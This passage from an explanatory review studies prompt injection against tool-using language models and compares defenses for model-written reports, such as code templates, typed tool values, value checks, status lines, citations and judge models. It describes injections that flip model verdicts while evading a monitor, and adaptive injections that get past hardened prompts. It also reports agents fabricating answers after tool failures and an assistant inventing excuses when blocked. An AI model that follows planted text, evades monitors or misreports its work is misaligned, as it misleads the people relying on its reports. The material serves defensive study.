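Huang and Deng class the two commands as blatant attacks and the other two attacks as subtle. The blatant attacks succeeded 64% of the time and the subtle ones 59%, a difference that is not statistically clear. Huang and Deng argue from this that the models were not just following commands, and they emphasise the false confirmation, which they say contains no command.

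The wording in their appendix weakens that argument, because the false confirmation ends with a polite request to phrase the summary accordingly. The false correction is a better test because it only asserts that the result line was wrong and gives a different conclusion. It flipped 47% of answers, compared with 70% for a command in the same place. That is still good evidence that a model can adopt a false statement without receiving an instruction.

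The models differed widely. The last column of the next table comes from a separate test with no injection, in which the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand.

| Model | Flipped, ordinary prompt | Flipped, hardened prompt | Contradicted the verdict under user pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% | 62% |
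| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% | Timed out |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% | 23% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B never changed its verdict when a user disagreed, but injections misled it more often than any of the other four models. A company that tested only how models respond to user disagreement would have picked the worst of the five at resisting injections.

#### What the hardened prompt left

The hardened prompt cut flips from 295 to 68. About 53% of those 68 were stealthy, compared with 57% before, so a verdict monitor would still have missed roughly half of them, or about 7% of all attempts.

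In Huang and Deng's counts, hardening reduced stealthy flips from about 168 to 36 and compliant flips from about 127 to 32, a drop of roughly three quarters or more in each case. This doesn't support their conclusion that hardening mainly removes compliant flips and barely helps with stealthy ones. Hardening did not, however, make the remaining flips easier for the verdict monitor to find.

The researchers then wrote two adaptive injections for an attacker who knows the hardened prompt. In one, the attacker claimed that the warning about untrusted text didn't apply to this note. It succeeded 43% of the time against the hardened prompt, about three times the rate of the ordinary injections. The other was written as a correction from whoever controlled the system's instructions, and succeeded 22% of the time. Against the ordinary prompt, they succeeded 64% and 75% of the time respectively,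 so the hardened prompt still helped against both.

#### How far the results extend

Huang and Deng tested five models on a single desktop-class computer and left out frontier models, so the 61% is not an estimate for the models that large companies now sell. They also wrote only a handful of injection templates and allowed the attacker one message, with no chance to revise it. A determined attacker might succeed more often than these templates did, and a model trained extensively against injections might resist them much better than these five.

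Every question had two possible answers, so the study counted only complete reversals, not answers that gave the right conclusion but exaggerated a doubt or left out a condition. Huang and Deng expect the same gap wherever a model reports a tool's result in its own words. That is plausible, since a certificate for a formula doesn't verify the sentences the model writes afterwards, but they tested only logical formulas.

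The fixed format also made monitoring easier than it would be for a weekly report. Each answer ended with its conclusion in one of two prescribed forms, so a program could read the conclusion without interpreting the explanation above it, which the study didn't score. An enforcer could correct the conclusion and still leave a misleading explanation in place. In the accounts assistant's report, the audit claim can appear in any paragraph and in any wording, so a program would have to find and interpret the claim before checking it.

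## How far can free prose be checked or kept out of the answer?

The surest way to keep a false audit claim out of the weekly report is to stop the model from writing about audits and have code print what the company's records show. Weaker remedies let the model write the report but restrict where its numbers come from, check its claims afterwards, or ask a second model whether the text is faithful.

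Most of the evidence comes from studies without an attacker, in which a tool fails or is missing and the model invents an answer. A guarantee enforced by code should carry over to prompt injection, because the code works the same way whatever led the model to write a false value. Measured rates are less likely to carry over, since an attacker can search for text that makes the model fail more often.

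### Printing the claim from code

If the company keeps an audit register, a short program can fill in a fixed template:

```
function audit_line(supplier):
    entry = AUDIT_REGISTER.latest(supplier)
    if entry does not exist:
        return supplier + ": no audit on record"
    return supplier + ": " + entry.result + " on " + entry.date
```

For S-207 this prints "S-207: no audit on record", whatever the supplier claims by email. The method works only when a record determines the answer, which is the condition in Huang and Deng's second theorem.

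Code should also choose the template. If the model chooses from eight templates, an attacker who controls the model can choose any of the eight sentences. That gives the attacker three bits of influence, far less than free prose allows, but one wrong sentence can be enough to mislead readers. Pandey and Bhujang's templated summaries had this weakness.

A fixed template can prevent some omissions too. If every report has a line for failed inspections, and code fills it from the warehouse's records, an injection can't make the model leave the line out.

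When there is no record to check a supplier's claim against, code can attribute the claim to the supplier: "S-207 wrote that it passed its annual audit. No record confirms this." This is true even if the audit never took place, because it only reports what the supplier wrote. Code has to add the attribution, since a model might leave it out even when asked to include it.

### Letting values enter only through tools

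A less restrictive approach lets the model write prose, but accepts a number or identifier only if a tool produced it. *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applies this principle to a set of tools for planning how to insert genes into a genome. Each tool returns a typed result with the value, its source, its uncertainty and whether the request was within the tool's scope. If the tool can't compute a value, it returns "unknown". The results are frozen, so later code can't change a value's source or clear a warning by ordinary assignment.

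Ali and colleagues tested three models on 40 planning goals. Each goal required six quantities that only a tool could compute, for a total of 240 per model. The last two columns of the table show how many of these each model obtained through a tool. The first of the two columns includes explicit unknowns, and the second includes only actual numbers.

| Model | Invented, ordinary prompt | Invented, told not to | Invented, with tools | Obtained through a tool | Obtained as a number |
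|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% | 54% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% | 20% |

The rates for the ordinary prompt are high partly because it told the models to fill in all six quantities. When the models were told not to fabricate, the count fell to zero out of 240, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%. With the tools, an invented number cannot enter a typed result, so that part of the protection doesn't depend on the model.

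The guarantee covers only the typed results, not the model's free prose. Each model answered two or three of the 40 goals in prose without calling a tool. The protection also ends when a result leaves the program as ordinary JSON, which other software can edit. The developers wrote the goals and scoring rules, with no outside review.

A value with a known source can still be wrong. One PEN-STACK tool predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions correlated with measurements at 0.57 when it used detailed data, but at only about 0.16 with the data it uses by default. With the default data, it still returns a number, marked as not validated. Similarly, if the accounts assistant had a tool that extracted audit results from emails, the tool would return S-207's false claim as a value with a correctly recorded source. To prevent this, the company would have to accept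 audit results only from trusted tools.

The words around a correct value can also be false. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes a case from real use in which Anthropic's Fable 5 mixed accurate tables of numbers with fabricated explanations. A single case cannot show how common the problem is, but a rule about where numbers come from would not have stopped this one.

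### Checking values after the model has written them

A program can also let the model write its answer and then compare the values in it with what the tools returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested such checks on four agents that used files, databases and a local web server. The researchers made tools fail in nine ways across 30 tasks, totalling 2,100 runs, and graded the answers against known results. Without a monitor, the agents fabricated an answer in 17.3% of runs.

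Their monitor applies up to four checks to a final answer:

1. For a total, average or count, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if it differs.
2. Code extracts the answer's main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate it.
4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one asked.

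After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The next table compares the full monitor with a version that omits the fourth check.

| Outcome | No monitor | Code checks on the answer | Code checks and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Reported the failure or gave no result | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated when a tool returned partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

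Kaynar and colleagues call the middle version "code-only", but describe it as having only the fourth check switched off. In the full monitor, the second model also advises the agent on earlier steps after an error. If it still did so in the code-only version, the improvement can't be attributed to the code checks alone.

The code checks did not help when a tool returned partial data. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales file and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Recalculating from the rows it had received would give the same wrong total. If the tool also returned the expected number of rows, code could detect that some were missing.

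#### What an attacker can do to these checks

If S-207 claims an audit score of 96 in an email, a program that searches every tool output will find the 96 and accept it, because the email is a tool output too. The program must search only sources that the attacker can't write to, for the same reason that a payment check can't rely on a supplier's tracking page.

The second check is also lenient, because it requires only one genuine value. A report with a correct payment total would pass even if the next sentence contained the false audit claim.

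A value can come from a tool and still be wrong for the question. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A check that only looks for the value in the tool's output would accept Manchester's temperature in an answer about London. The check also has to confirm that the call used the right city, supplier or date.

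Gurram's scoring program did this by working out the correct calls from each question and running them again. This was possible because the questions came from templates and the tools were simulations. Few companies could build the same check for a report on what suppliers wrote that week.

A poorly designed check can also reject good answers. In another of Gurram's tests, a monitor withheld any answer from GPT-4o-mini containing a number that no tool had returned. Only 24% of the 62 answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all the model's answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. This was partly because the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. The percentages come from a crude comparison with reference texts that Gurram considers unreliable, so their exact values mean little.

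### Requiring a status or a source

A developer can require the model to declare whether it obtained the data it needed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about fictional internal systems, such as a request for a bank account's balance. The tool always returned something unusable. Under an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 14.10% of 688 cases, either by giving a value the tool had not supplied or inventing a reason for refusing.

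Under this prompt, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Sethi and colleagues then told the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED, which cut dishonest answers to 0.87% overall. Telling the model to verify the data, without requiring such a line, reduced them only to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording.

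A program could also read the line. A judge model rated at least 99.69% of the answers that declared a failure as honest reports. When the model omitted the line, it fabricated an answer 46% to 49% of the time, so a program could reject any answer without the line.

A status line confirms that retrieval failed, but it doesn't confirm that the prose beneath it is faithful. Sethi and colleagues found answers with a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation. Because the tool failed in every test, the results don't show how often the model would wrongly report a failure when the data was fine.

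This remedy works poorly against injection, because the model writes the status line and planted text can influence what it writes. In attack B the attacker doesn't need to influence the status line, because the assistant retrieves S-207's email successfully and "OK" is the correct status, even though the report repeats the email's false claim.

It would be safer for code to set the status. Sethi and colleagues suggest detecting unusable results at the tool and turning them into explicit errors. Their results imply that this should reduce fabrication, but they haven't tested it.

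#### Checking a citation

Requiring a source for each claim gives a program more to check. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find places where a web application lets one user reach another user's data. Its system, FLINT, has a model list each access to stored data and cite the lines of code that are supposed to restrict it. A separate program confirms that the cited lines exist, traces where their values come from, and works out whether the check they contain applies on every path to the data. FLINT treats an access as unguarded unless this program can verify a check.

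One application checked a record to decide whether a user could delete an access token, but it had built that record from the user's own identity, so the check approved everyone. The model quoted the check accurately and cited it as protection. FLINT's program rejected the model's claim because it found that nothing in the record came from the stored token.

On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model alone flagged 46.7%. Yang and colleagues also tried 2,926 fabricated claims and 34 samples designed to mislead the system, and none got FLINT to approve an access known to be unguarded. This is better evidence about attacks than the fabrication studies offer, since some of the inputs were adversarial. However, FLINT's guarantee doesn't cover any access that the model fails to list, and it depends on assumptions about the code,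 such as that functions with permission-related names do what their names suggest.

FLINT can verify a cited check because programming languages have precise rules. A program can also confirm that a report quotes an email correctly, but English has no comparable rules for deciding whether one passage supports another. S-207 did write in its email that it passed the audit, so the quotation would be genuine.

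The company could accept only its own register as a source for audit claims. To enforce this, a program would have to recognise every sentence that makes an audit claim, which is difficult in free prose. The model could instead submit each claim as typed fields, such as the supplier, the result and the register entry. Code could then check the fields and print the sentence.

Citing the right document doesn't ensure a correct answer either. Sánchez gave six leading models questions about fictional financial documents and required them to list the files they used as evidence. Even when the folder held only the documents that contained the answers, the models got 11% to 17% of the questions wrong. Sánchez warns that some of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

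### Asking a model whether the text is faithful

A second model can check whether the report's text follows from its sources, including sentences that no mechanical check covers. Like learned resistance, however, its verdicts carry no guarantee, and they vary widely in quality.

An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor asked a model whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The later version first checked the numbers with code, then asked the model only whether the agent had answered the right question. Adding that narrower check cut fabrications from 13.4% to 10.8%.

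Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge model and prompt with the majority verdict of three people. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges saw only a description of each task, so the study doesn't measure how well they would do if they also had the tool results. The people didn't have the tool results either, and when their verdict differed from that of Gurram's scoring program, the tool results supported the program in 16 of 18 cases and the people in none.

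Giving the judge the sources creates a different problem in attack B. The audit sentence follows from one of those sources, S-207's email, so even a perfectly accurate judge of faithfulness would approve the sentence. A judge given only the company's records would find no support for the sentence, but it would also find none for accurate statements based on emails. The email can also influence a judge that reads it, just as it can influence a detector.

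### Could rejections teach a model to fabricate better?

A validator that rejects a report usually sends it back for another attempt. Repeated rejections could teach the model to write false statements that pass the check.

Retries can increase the number of false reports even if the model learns nothing. Let $a$ be the probability that a draft is true and passes, and $f$ the probability that it is false and passes. With one attempt, the company receives a false report with probability $f$. If the model can retry until a draft passes, and the probabilities stay the same, this becomes:

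$$\frac{f}{a+f}$$

With $a$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, the chance of receiving a false report rises from 5% to 20%. If the rules reject every honest draft, $a$ is 0 and every report that passes is false. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for passing the validator could make matters worse, because it would favour any false drafts that passed.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) provide related evidence in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* They had GPT-4o play a bank's assistant while a program blocked the action the customer wanted. Another model played the increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then changed the assistant's instructions and data to remove honest ways out of the conversation, such as admitting to being an AI or citing a policy.

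While the assistant still had those ways out, the program rejected 89 actions over 360 turns and the assistant invented no excuses. After the researchers removed some or all of those ways out, the assistant invented excuses in 6 of 8 long sessions. In a separate session, it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module that didn't exist.

Two of the long sessions had 46 rejections each, but one had invented excuses in a single turn and the other in 30, so the number of rejections doesn't explain the difference. The second session allowed fewer honest responses, which suggests that this restriction matters more than rejection itself, though the study used one older model and some of its instructions hinted at making excuses.

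The study doesn't test the hypothesis directly, because the program checked the assistant's actions rather than its excuses and the researchers did no training. Kaynar and colleagues came closer to testing it by letting agents revise rejected answers once. Fabrication fell overall, and they graded the answers against known results, so falsehoods that passed the monitor still counted. But the effect of one revision is weak evidence for the effect of many, or of training. While developing FLINT, Yang and colleagues found false claims that got past earlier versions of their rules, so a validator's rules can have gaps that a model could find.

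The hypothesis is therefore plausible but largely untested. A company can reduce the risk with little effort by always accepting "no record found" as a valid answer and limiting the number of retries. A developer who trains a model against a validator should also grade some accepted answers against facts the validator doesn't use.

### What attack B can still achieve

The table applies each remedy to the sentence "S-207 passed its annual audit in September", which the model took from S-207's email.

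| Remedy | What happens to the audit sentence | What can still mislead the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Code prints the audit line | The report says there is no audit on record | Any free prose elsewhere in the report |
| Values only from trusted tools | Blocked as a typed audit result, but not as an ordinary sentence | A true value with a false interpretation |
| Value checks | Usually passes, since it has no figure to recalculate and the email contains the same words | The same, plus values from incomplete data |
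| Status line | Passes with a correct "OK" | Any false statement in the email |
| Citation | Passes if emails count as sources | A genuine quotation of a false claim |
| Model as judge | Depends on the judge and on which sources it sees | Anything the judge misses |

Even if code prints the audit line, an attacker could use the rest of the report. Suppose the ledger shows that the company paid S-104 four days late. The model might write, "The late payment to S-104 points to a supply problem, so S-207 is the safer choice." The payment, the date and both supplier identifiers are correct, but the interpretation has no basis.

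An injection could also change the report's emphasis. The report might open with three sentences about S-207's low prices and mention its failed inspection in the last line. Every fact would be present and true, so the report would pass a check on individual claims. Code can set the order of the lines it prints, but it has no general rule for how prominent a fact should be in free prose.

### What restricting prose costs

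These remedies make the assistant less useful to different degrees. With PEN-STACK's tools, the smallest model invented nothing but obtained only 27% of the quantities it needed. Kaynar and colleagues' full monitor made three of the four agents more accurate, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it cut fabrications by 6.9 percentage points and correct answers by 5.7 points. Across the study, the recalculation step misread some tasks and rejected some correct answers.

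How much the accounts assistant's report loses without free prose depends on what the manager wants from it. Payments, open orders and inspection results are already in the company's records, so code can print them with little loss. But the manager may also want to know if a supplier is unhappy about late payments or expects a shortage next month. That kind of news arrives in emails, and no template can anticipate all of it.

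A company could divide the report into two parts. Code would print the first part from trusted records. The model would summarise the emails in the second, under a code-printed heading that marks it as unverified. The company could then require staff to check any claim from the second part against an independent source before acting on it. This keeps most of the report's value, but the manager still reads both parts, and a false sentence in the second can still affect which supplier the manager calls.
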